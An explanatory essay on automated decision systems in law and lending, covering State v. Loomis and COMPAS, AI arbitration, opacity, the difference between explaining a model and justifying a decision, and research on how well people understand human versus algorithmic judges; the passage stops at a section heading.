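# Human and algorithmic decision-makers: understanding, being understood, and accountability

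## What changes when a machine judges a person

Courts, welfare agencies, banks and employers now use software to help make many of their decisions about people. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision, or supplies a score or recommendation for it, together with the rules and staff around the software. The decision-subject is the person the decision is about, such as a defendant awaiting sentence or a loan applicant. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether decision-subjects can understand what such a system does, whether the system can understand anything about them, and who answers for the result. These worries apply to human decision-makers too, since people have always faced judges and officials whose thinking they could not follow. Any complaint about the software therefore needs to be checked against the human it advises or replaces.

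The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016) is an early ruling on one such system and already contains much of the later argument.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five counts. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious counts, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the rest but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin means the sentencing judge may still consider them.

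The court then ordered a background report on Loomis, which included a risk assessment from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce a bar chart that rates three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison.

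Judge Scott Horne nonetheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools. The two sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, reported that he received another two and a half years for a parole violation.

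Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had denied him due process. He could not test whether the score was accurate, because Northpointe treats how COMPAS weighs the factors as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could hardly assess the score any better, since a sentencing court did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

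The justices upheld the sentence. Writing for the court, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the report's accuracy because he and the judge had seen the same copy. It listed 21 questions and answers, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and Loomis could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have used other evidence to argue that the score was too high. This answers about half of the complaint, because a defendant who confirms that he has twelve arrests still doesn't know how much they affect his score. Because the calculation was secret, the two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the State maintained that it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown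 that the judge relied on it.

The court acknowledged that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The justices accepted this so long as the score was one piece of information among several.

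Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, and judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population.

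The justices upheld Loomis's sentence even though Horne had listed the risk tools among his grounds for refusing probation. They accepted Horne's explanation, given at a later hearing, that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without them. This is thin evidence, because Horne was giving his own account of what would have influenced him while his sentence was under challenge, and Loomis could not test that account any more than he could test COMPAS. However, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the sentence if it had never mentioned the score.

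Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority opinion but wrote separately about how little the court knew about COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without comment.

### Rules, statistics and language models

COMPAS is one kind of automated decision system, and what a decision-subject could hope to understand depends a good deal on the kind.

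Some systems apply fixed rules that people wrote. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice described a plan to automate the country's order for payment procedure, a simple way for creditors to pursue claims against debtors. One department of one courthouse handles these claims, which make up around half of all Estonian civil cases. The law defines each of the procedure's few steps, so a programmer can program them, and a debtor with a copy of the code of civil procedure could in principle find the step that went against them.

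Other systems use a statistical model, in which the weight of each factor comes from data about past cases. COMPAS is one of the simpler ones. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a linear model, where each factor simply adds to or subtracts from the total. Abrahamson's opinion cites a study in which a model with just four variables (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. Most risk tools in use seem to rely on similarly old-fashioned models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world case of advanced machine learning in the field, a parole tool in Pennsylvania that combines the outputs of many decision trees.

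These tools predict moderately well. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen reoffender as higher risk than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

A language model, which generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing, can write out reasons for a decision, unlike a payment rule or a risk score. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from the American Arbitration Association, describes a system that reads the parties' claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award with citations to the record. (Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to accept a decision from someone other than a court.) The draft looks like what a human arbitrator would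 write, but this resemblance does not show whether the written reasons produced the outcome.

It also matters whether the machine decides or advises. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish the machine's prediction, which uses only recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history, from the judge's. A judge can also see things the data leave out, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, but the judge's prediction is also subject to noise, such as fatigue. The judge makes the final decision and may also care about deterrence or retribution, which a prediction of reoffending does not measure. A tool can therefore be more accurate than judges without improving decisions, because judges are free to ignore it and often do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

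In a separate opinion in *Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to turn the line between deciding and advising into law. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with everything else, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The distinction is clear on paper, but in practice only the judge can observe which of the two happened.

### Where machines adjudicate in late 2026

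The most commonly cited example of a machine judge, Estonia's, is false. In March 2019 Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. In a 2022 statement, the ministry called the Wired article misleading and said the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even an ambition for one. The ministry's machine-learning projects at the time transcribed hearings and removed names from published decisions. It did want to automate procedural steps, including some procedural decisions, and it did not rule out using AI to assist judges later.

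China's courts have gone much further in using AI, but there too its official role is to assist judges. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, and that judges remain responsible for the decisions.

The American Arbitration Association's system comes closer than either to a machine that adjudicates. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) dates its launch to November 2025 and its dedicated rules to 18 February 2026. The system takes only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can resolve on documents alone, without a hearing, and both parties must opt in. The developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), it works from libraries of structured legal prompts.

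In the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator service, the parties file their submissions, and the software summarises them and lets the parties correct the summaries. The software also picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster, and either party may reject the choice. It then proposes the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each one and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues it. The association's own early figures, on its *AI Arbitrator* page, put the savings at 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Early in 2026 the association expected to extend the service to other disputes within the year, but in autumn 2026 the page still listed only two-party construction cases decided on documents.

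The association insists that a human decides every case. Its answer to the question of what happens when the software gets it wrong is "The AI assists, but the decision—and accountability—stays human." It also assures users that the process is not a black box, yet the parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They get only the final text, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a quick read. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* also criticizes the association for having published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. A finished draft with citations is probably harder to set aside than a risk score, which is one line in a file that a judge can skip, and setting the draft aside certainly means more work for a busy arbitrator.

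Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel decision in which a Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because it found that the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when an award contains no glaring errors, such as invented citations.

### Opacity in machines and in people

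A decision process is opaque when the people concerned cannot understand it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) traces opacity to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. These sources call for different remedies, and all three also occur to some degree in human decision-making.

Secrecy was the main problem in *Loomis*. If COMPAS is close to a linear model, Northpointe could have made most of its workings clear by publishing the weights. Human institutions also keep secrets. Abrahamson pointed out that her own court generally did not explain why it accepted some outside briefs and refused others, and that its orders had been inconsistent.

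A system is complex when it has so many parts that no one person understands the whole. A large language model in use combines its training data, several rounds of training, content filters and an interface, and any of them might account for a given output. Lazar adds that engineers have little reason to stop adding parts, since the system works whether or not anyone understands it. A bureaucracy is also complex in this sense, though a single judge passing a sentence is not. Loomis's sentence drew on the work of a report writer, a corrections department, a software company, two sets of lawyers and a judge.

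Machine learning can be inscrutable even when nothing about it is secret, because it can find patterns across millions or billions of relations between variables, with sudden jumps and reversals that people can't follow. Rules written by people don't have this problem, however long they get, but human judgement has a version of it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court complained that decisions about treatment and length of supervision had often rested on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". Nobody can inspect an intuition directly, but a judge, unlike COMPAS, can answer a question about it in terms that other people recognise, though the answer may not be true.

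The larger difference between human and machine may be how many people their judgments affect. A judge with odd intuitions affects the people in one courtroom. Lazar observes that, in the past, no individual could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. The head of Northpointe can now influence them by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness instead of another.

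This is why the dispute is partly about power, and three terms from political theory and the study of government help to clarify it. Power has procedural legitimacy when those who hold it exercise it within limits, by known rules, and open to challenge. Loomis's complaint about the trade secret concerned this kind of legitimacy. Authority is the right of a particular person or body to decide, which gives others a reason to comply. Judge Horne had authority and Northpointe did not, so it mattered a great deal whether Horne had relied on the score or merely looked at it. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Horne had to defend his sentence before a higher court, while Northpointe offered to explain itself to the same court and was refused.

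One question is whether the person being judged can understand the judgement. Loomis knew his scores and the answers that went into them, but not how the scores were calculated from the answers. Judge Horne also gave his reasons in plain words in open court, but Loomis had to trust that they were the real ones.

Another question is whether the judge, human or machine, can understand the person being judged. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. COMPAS works largely from criminal history, and nothing in the court's description of it suggests that the score could reflect his account. Judge Horne heard the account, compared it with the prosecution's version and did not believe it. Wisconsin's appeal courts defer to trial judges partly because they see the defendant's demeanour, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify demeanour as noise.

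## Explaining a model and justifying a decision

If Northpointe had shown Eric Loomis exactly how COMPAS turned his answers into scores, he would have known why he scored high, but not whether a high score was a good reason to refuse him probation. People use the word "explanation" for both kinds of knowledge, and researchers who study how to explain software often hope that the first will lead to the second. Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that explanations are valued in most of this research as a way to assess whether a decision is justified.

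An invented lender makes the gap easier to see, because its whole model fits on one line. It lends to anyone who scores at least 620 on this formula:

score = 600 + 2 × (months in current job) − 40 × (missed payments) − 30 if the applicant lives in district D

One applicant has been in the same job for 40 months, has missed one payment and lives in D. The score is 600 + 80 − 40 − 30 = 610, so the lender refuses the loan.

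### Four answers to the question "why?"

When the applicant asks why, the lender could answer that the software received the values 40, 1 and D, applied its weights and calculated a score of 610. An answer like this, which describes what caused the output, is a model explanation. Some causes occur before the formula is applied. If a clerk had typed 4 months instead of 40, the score would have been 538, and the typing error would be the most important cause to know about.

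The lender could instead state the rule it applied, which is the formula and the cut-off of 620. The rule covers everybody, so the applicant can also use it to work out how the lender would treat anyone else. It stays the same whether or not the clerk types the applicant's details correctly, so an applicant who suspects a mistake in their file needs to see the inputs. An applicant who suspects that the lender is unfair to people in D needs to see the rule.

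A motivating reason is the consideration on which a decision-maker actually acted. The formula has no motives of its own, but the people who design and use it do. The manager who added the district to the formula may have seen figures showing more defaults there, or she may have wanted fewer customers from the ethnic group that mostly lives there. The formula would be the same in either case. The loan officer who sent the refusal may have acted only on the number on the screen.

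A justifying reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. If a loan applicant could not afford the repayments, that would be a good reason to refuse the loan, even if the manager who refused it acted out of prejudice and nobody at the lender had checked the applicant's income.

These answers can also differ when no software is involved. A loan officer can reject an applicant because she dislikes people from D, cite the branch's rule on missed payments in her letter, and happen to be right that the applicant could not afford the loan.

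People want different answers depending on their role. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that the people who build a system ask whether it is working as intended, while people subject to its decisions are more likely to ask whether they are being treated fairly or what they could do differently next time. A list of causes may be all an engineer needs, but the question about fairness calls for a reason that justifies the decision, which a list of causes cannot provide, however detailed.

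Lazar instead defines an explanation of an act as an account of how and why it occurred, including the cause, the rule and the motivating reason. A mere justification is an account of why the act was permissible or impermissible, but not of how it came about. A justifying explanation covers both. The lender gives an explanation when it says that the applicant scored 610 and lost 30 points for living in D. It gives a mere justification when it says that a lender may turn away anyone who has missed a payment. To give a justifying explanation, it would have to say why it deducts points for the district and why that is acceptable.

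If the district rule is indefensible, the lender cannot justify the refusal but can still explain it. Lazar thinks people may need explanations most when a decision was unjustified. He also objects that a justification alone does not show how the powerful reached a decision or whether they had the authority to make it. This objection is part of his wider argument that legitimate power has to be public.

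### Dividing up the score

Methods for explaining a single output often either divide the score among the inputs or identify a change that would have reversed the result. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls these explanations outcome-based because they describe the facts that mattered in one case. A logic-based explanation describes some or all of the model's rules.

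Attribution, or dividing up the score, requires a comparison. Saying that 40 months in a job added 80 points is not very informative if most applicants get a similar number of points for their time in a job. A natural comparison is the average applicant, who in this example has 30 months in the job and 0.5 missed payments. One applicant in five lives in D, and the average score is 634.

| Input | This applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
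|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months in job | 40 | 30 | +2 | +20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −40 | −20 |
| Lives in D | 1 | 0.2 | −30 | −24 |

The contributions add up to −24, which is exactly the distance from 634 to 610. More generally, a linear model has the form

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where b is the starting value, the x's are a person's inputs and the w's are the weights. If a stands for the average applicant, the contribution of input i is

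cᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ)

and the score is the average score plus all the contributions:

f(x) = f(a) + c₁ + … + cₙ

The sum works out neatly because each input in a linear model has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. If the lender deducted 30 points only from residents of D who had also missed a payment, the deduction would depend on both facts together, and any split between them would be a matter of convention.

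The answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The address contributes −24 rather than −30 because the average applicant loses 6 points for address. Compared with the average resident of D, the applicant's address contributes nothing. That second explanation would be accurate but would not show the district's effect on the score. The dispute in *Loomis* over how COMPAS used gender was of the same kind.

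### The nearest different outcome

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have led to a different result. Selbst and Barocas describe a version by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who look for "the smallest change to the world" that would do it. They picture each person as a point in a space with one dimension for each input, and measure the shortest distance from that point to the region where the answer is yes. For an applicant x who falls short of a cut-off t, the task is to find the alternative x′ that

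minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where d is some measure of the distance between two sets of inputs. If only input i changes and the model is linear, that input has to change by (t − f(x)) / wᵢ to reach the cut-off exactly. The applicant is 10 points short and each month in the job adds 2, so five more months would be enough. The same calculation asks for a quarter fewer missed payments or a third of a move out of D. Since neither comes in fractions, the other options are no missed payments, for a score of 650, or an address elsewhere, for a score of 640.

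Which of these changes is nearest depends on how the lender measures distance. In raw units, a change of five months is larger than a change of one payment or one address. But if the lender divides each change by how much applicants typically differ on that input, the five months becomes the nearest change, because people's time in a job can vary by years. Selbst and Barocas mention other measures, such as how easily people can control a factor or how much it would cost them to change it. They found no formal guidance in American credit law on which to use.

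The lender's letter tells the applicant that five more months in the job would have secured the loan. This is true, and it is useful to someone who can wait five months, provided they miss no more payments and the lender does not change the formula. But the letter does not mention D, and the applicant cannot know that they would have scored 640 without the district rule.

Selbst and Barocas complain that explanations of this kind take the rules as given and help people follow them, which shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the designers to the person who suffers it. They add that Wachter and her colleagues concede that someone who wants to contest a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it.

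*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives the applicant somewhat more information. Its method produces the rule that applied to a person and a set of changes that would reverse the outcome. Here the rule might be that the lender refuses residents of D who have missed at least one payment and have been in their job for less than 45 months. One of the changes could be a different address, so the applicant would at least learn that the district mattered.

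Advice about what to change also becomes less reliable as the scoring system becomes stranger. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real credit-scoring system in 1980. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there for between six months and one year and five months, and 27 if they had lived there for up to three years and five months. The score did not return to 39 until they had stayed for seven and a half years. An applicant five months into a tenancy who followed the sensible-sounding advice to stay would soon have lost nine points.

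The invented lender's formula is highly interpretable because a person with a pencil can follow it from inputs to output. Many machine-learning models are not, and their users rely on a post hoc explanation, an account that another method or person produces afterwards. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call this approach "fool's gold" and tell lawmakers who want transparency to look to interpretable models instead, though they admit that these may sometimes be less accurate. An interpretable model removes the risk that the explanation misdescribes the system, but a lender can still send out a letter that leaves out the district.

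### A complete explanation of an unjustified decision

American lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, but several reasons can qualify equally. Taylor imagined an applicant who falls one point short in a system that adds up eight factors. Every factor is then a principal reason, since a small improvement in any of them would have changed the result. Likewise, a longer time in the job, a clean payment record or another address would each have been enough for the applicant from D. The lender can truthfully cite whichever it prefers, including "Length of employment", which is one of the 24 ready-made reasons on the official sample form.

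If the lender stops choosing what to disclose and publishes everything, including the formula, the cut-off and each contribution, the applicant has a complete explanation of the model and can see the 30-point deduction for living in D. But suppose people in D repay just as well as people elsewhere with the same job and payment records, and the deduction dates from a year when the district's main factory closed. The lender then has no good reason for the deduction, and the applicant would have qualified comfortably without it. The explanation is still as complete as it would be if the deduction were justified.

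Disclosure may not even embarrass a lender with bad motives. Selbst and Barocas point out that a lender who uses known proxies for race can honestly list them as reasons for a refusal without saying why they are relevant. A resident of D whose letter lists "address" as a reason also sees only their own outcome, so they cannot tell how often the lender turns down people from other groups.

Sometimes an explanation is enough to condemn a decision, because people already have a standard to judge it by. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically sent thousands of debt notices to people it had flagged as overpaid benefits recipients. A class action against the government revealed that the software relied on "income averaging", a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. Once the rule was known, the law settled the matter. In the case of district D, people who learned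 the rule would still have to argue about whether lenders may count an applicant's address against them.

### A justified decision that nobody can explain

The lender later replaces its formula with a model that uses thousands of inputs and was trained on millions of past loans. The same applicant asks for a loan whose monthly repayments are larger than their monthly income. The model rejects the application, and nobody, including the engineers, can say which inputs led to the rejection. Anyone with the applicant's payslip can show why this was the right decision, even though the applicant's income may have played no part in the model's output.

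This case is easy because a fact outside the model justifies the decision. Often, though, the only justification for a decision is the model's good record. That can be enough in medicine, where many patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors understand better. Lazar accepts this but thinks it depends on features that many other uses of software lack. In medicine, researchers can test the treatment in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to get well.

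A lender is in a weaker position than a doctor. It can check whether the people it lent to repaid, but never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Lazar makes the same point about defendants whom judges keep in jail before trial. The lender's interests also differ from the applicant's, since a lender can make large profits with a cautious model that turns away thousands of reliable people.

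### Inscrutable and nonintuitive rules

Selbst and Barocas think critics of machine learning have confused two properties. A model is inscrutable, by their test, if people cannot work out in their heads how changing some of the inputs would affect the output. A model is nonintuitive if people can follow its rules but cannot sensibly explain why those rules work.

The lender's original formula is neither. If it took 30 points off anyone who applied using the web browser that came with their computer, instead of penalising people in D, it would become nonintuitive but no harder to calculate. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study that found a similar pattern in employment, where employees who had installed a different browser stayed longer in their jobs.

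People need a usable description of a model's rules when the model is inscrutable, but when the rules are nonintuitive, they need to know why the rules are what they are, which a clearer description does not explain. Selbst and Barocas argue that the law and technical research focus almost entirely on description. They also argue that insisting on causes instead of correlations does not solve the problem, because the real causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any pattern in the data.

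In practice, people usually rely on intuition to judge a model from a description of how it works. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see that something is wrong. The pattern in the hospital data was real, but it arose because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got more attention there. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead, in which case a doctor would have had no idea whether this was an error or a discovery.

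People can also find an intuitive explanation too easily. In another well-known example, a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether there was snow in the picture. It seems obvious that the model would associate snow with wolves, but Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal it was and had to look it up.

The same thing could happen with the lender. If D is a poor district, the deduction won't surprise most people who read the formula, while the browser rule will probably attract complaints. Yet the browser might predict repayment well and the district not at all.

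Some legal scholars would nonetheless make intuition the default test. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich consider a hiring model that uses a factor linked to both job performance and membership of a protected group. If nobody can explain why the factor predicts performance, they would presume that it serves as a proxy for the group unless the employer proves otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that some unknown third factor may account for the link, so the presumption would catch odd but legitimate patterns. They are right, but somebody has to bear the consequences of not knowing, and an employer or lender is much better placed to investigate than the person it turned down.

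Selbst and Barocas would rather have developers document how a model was developed. The records should cover what the developers valued, what constraints they worked under, how these shaped the model, and how its outputs feed into final decisions. A lender might want to minimise defaults, maximise profit or reach people whom other lenders overlook, and each aim could lead to a cut-off other than 620. Good records would also show the applicant who added the district, on what evidence, and whether anyone had tried leaving it out, which can't be learned from the formula.

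### Disclosing the justification instead

Some philosophers want institutions to disclose what justifies a system rather than how it works inside. Under one such proposal, design publicity, a lender would first state its goals and the limits on how it pursues them. For example, it might aim to profit from loans that people repay, without discriminating by ethnicity. It would then explain how it measures these goals and limits, including what counts as a default and whether avoiding discrimination means wrongly refusing reliable payers at the same rate in every group. It would publish how well the system performs by those measures and what data it used to test this. Finally, it would prove that it applies the same system to everyone, which is technically possible even when the model is a black box.

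This could expose the district rule. If living in D makes no difference to repayment, borrowers from D who score 620 should repay as reliably as borrowers elsewhere who score 650, and a table of repayment by score and district would show this. An applicant could not learn it from their own letter. However, the lender would have to publish that table, and it might not consider districts relevant to fairness. Design publicity would at least make the lender's definition of fairness public, so that residents of D could object to it.

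Proof of equal treatment would achieve less. It would stop the manager from approving a nephew who scored 610, but it wouldn't stop a lender from taking 30 points off everybody in D, because the lender would be applying that rule consistently. The proposal's supporters accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for fairness.

They also accept that any system based on predictions will often be wrong, so the lender will refuse some people who would have repaid. They borrow an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged institutions by the results they tend to produce rather than by each result. On this view, if the system is justified and the lender applies it consistently, the individual outcomes are also just. The applicant may dispute the lender's goals, measures or results, but may not ask for an exception. That seems a reasonable answer to someone refused because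 of a sound prediction that happened to be wrong, but it doesn't help someone refused because a clerk typed 4 instead of 40. That person needs to see their own file.

Under a proposal its supporters call algorithmic justifiability, a second AI system would write an argument for why each of a model's recommendations is correct, and a human would read it and decide whether to agree. The argument need not match how the model arrived at its recommendation. Supporters say that models mostly work with proxies, and that knowing which proxies influenced a model does not tell anyone whether it got the right answer.

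They illustrate this with Dave, an imaginary patient with late-stage cancer. A system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because of his ethnic group, which is correlated with something that does matter to the decision. Dave comes from a culture in which food is central and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it, and chemotherapy would probably take that away. His doctor knew his background but had overlooked its importance. An explanation of the model might have led her to reject good advice, because using ethnicity sounds damning, while a justification would have reminded her how much food matters to Dave.

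The proposal does less well with the applicant from D. The second system might write that a missed payment and less than four years in the job suggest more risk than the lender accepts. A language model could easily produce such a paragraph even if those reasons had nothing to do with the score. The supporters expect that an argument for a bad decision will usually contain a mistake that an expert can catch, such as an invented credit score or a step that does not follow. This argument contains no false statement about the applicant, but it leaves out that someone with the same record and a different address would have got the loan.

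The supporters consider a similar case, in which a bank's system holds black applicants to a higher standard than white ones and gives each black applicant a plausible reason. They would catch this through regular audits that compare the reasons across cases. Such an audit could also expose the district rule, if the auditor compared the applicant's file with that of someone who had the same record but lived elsewhere. But somebody has to run the audit, and the applicant, who has only one letter, can't make the comparison.

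They also doubt that looking inside the model would settle the question, because a system can use race, or a proxy for it, without overestimating the risk for any group. This is a fair point about D, where much depends on whether the address predicts default. But people can't ask whether it does until they know that the deduction exists.

They also argue that people judge human officials by whether their stated reasons are sensible and consistently applied, without trying to read their minds, so it would be unfair to demand more of a decision made with software. The Wisconsin justices required even less, accepting Judge Horne's word that the COMPAS score had made no difference to the sentence he imposed.

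The argument works only if the human really decides. A loan officer who finds the justification weak and approves the loan has made the formula irrelevant. If she just follows the screen, the formula still determines the outcome, and the written reasons can mislead people who rely on them. Suppose an applicant reads that 42 months in a job would make up for one missed payment. The applicant could wait two months and apply again, only to score 614 and be rejected.

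## Whether human decision-makers are easier to understand

A loan officer may believe the reasons she gives in a refusal letter even when they weren't the actual reasons for her decision. People still tend to feel that they could understand her thinking better than they could understand a formula, and psychologists have tested how far this feeling is justified.

### What people think they understand

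*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) reports three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiments used a method from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's habit of thinking that they know how something works until they have to explain it. In the first, participants read that parole decisions depend partly on how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Some then read that a judge on a parole board assesses this risk, and others read that the COMPAS software does. Everyone rated how well they understood how the judge or the software assessed the risk, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, while the rest first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever there was something they didn't know.

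People who gave their rating straight away gave the judge an average of 5.35 and COMPAS 3.96. Among those who had to explain first, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03, so the judge's lead was 0.19 points instead of 1.39. The other two experiments repeated the test with video job interviews and MRI scans for osteoarthritis.

| Decision-maker | Rated straight away | Rated after explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
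| Judge assessing risk | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| COMPAS assessing risk | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter watching interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm analysing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

Ratings fell more for the human every time, but people still rated the recruiter 0.8 points above the hiring algorithm after trying to explain both.

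These ratings measure how much people think they understand, not how much they do. The experiments show that people overrate their grasp of human judgement, but they can't show that a judge is as hard to understand as COMPAS. Bonezzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants knew nothing about the particular judge or recruiter. Loomis had more information than the participants because Judge Horne had given him reasons in open court.

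The researchers argue that the illusion is stronger when the decision-maker is human because people project their own reasoning onto others. Someone wondering how a judge assesses a prisoner imagines how they would do it themselves and assumes that the judge does much the same. People do this less with software because it is less like them.

To test this, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of their own judgement higher (4.53 against 3.98). Participants then rated their understanding of a judge or an algorithm, tried to explain it and rated it again. Among those told the task was easy, the rating fell by 1.38 for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was hard, it fell by 0.48 for the judge and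 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. Undermining people's confidence in their own judgement therefore shrank their illusion of understanding the judge but made no clear difference to their illusion of understanding the algorithm. Participants' ratings of how well they understood themselves also correlated more closely with their ratings for the judge (0.76) than for the algorithm (0.48).

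In another experiment, some participants wrote about what made them different from a radiologist or an algorithm before they rated it. Ratings of the radiologist fell by only 0.36 after these participants tried to explain the diagnosis, compared with 1.06 among those who hadn't done the writing exercise. Ratings of the algorithm again did not change significantly.

Some of the illusion remained when the researchers disrupted projection, so they regard projection as one cause among several. They also point out that projection could make people trust humans less. Someone who feels drawn to job candidates of their own sex may assume that the recruiter does too, and so prefer the algorithm.

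Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion in medicine in five experiments with 2,699 participants. People believed they understood a human provider's medical decisions better than an algorithm's, and this made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Brief interventions that increased their sense of understanding the algorithm made them more willing to use it. The same approach worked in a field study of Google advertisements for a skin cancer app, with 14,013 people. An advertiser could presumably also use it to make people feel they understand a bad app.

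### Reasons that miss the cause

Judges may not know the reasons for their own decisions much better than a bystander would. The classic grounds for this doubt come from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

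People confabulate when they sincerely give reasons for a choice that were not what caused it. A loan officer might reject an applicant because she dislikes people from district D, but blame a missed payment. She is lying if she knows her real reason, but if she believes the missed payment decided it, she is confabulating, and questioning her won't bring out the truth.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give each person the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

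People choosing stockings or photographs care little about the choice. Judges are trained professionals who hear both sides and know they will have to write down their reasons, so they might explain their decisions better.

### An appeal before 32 federal judges

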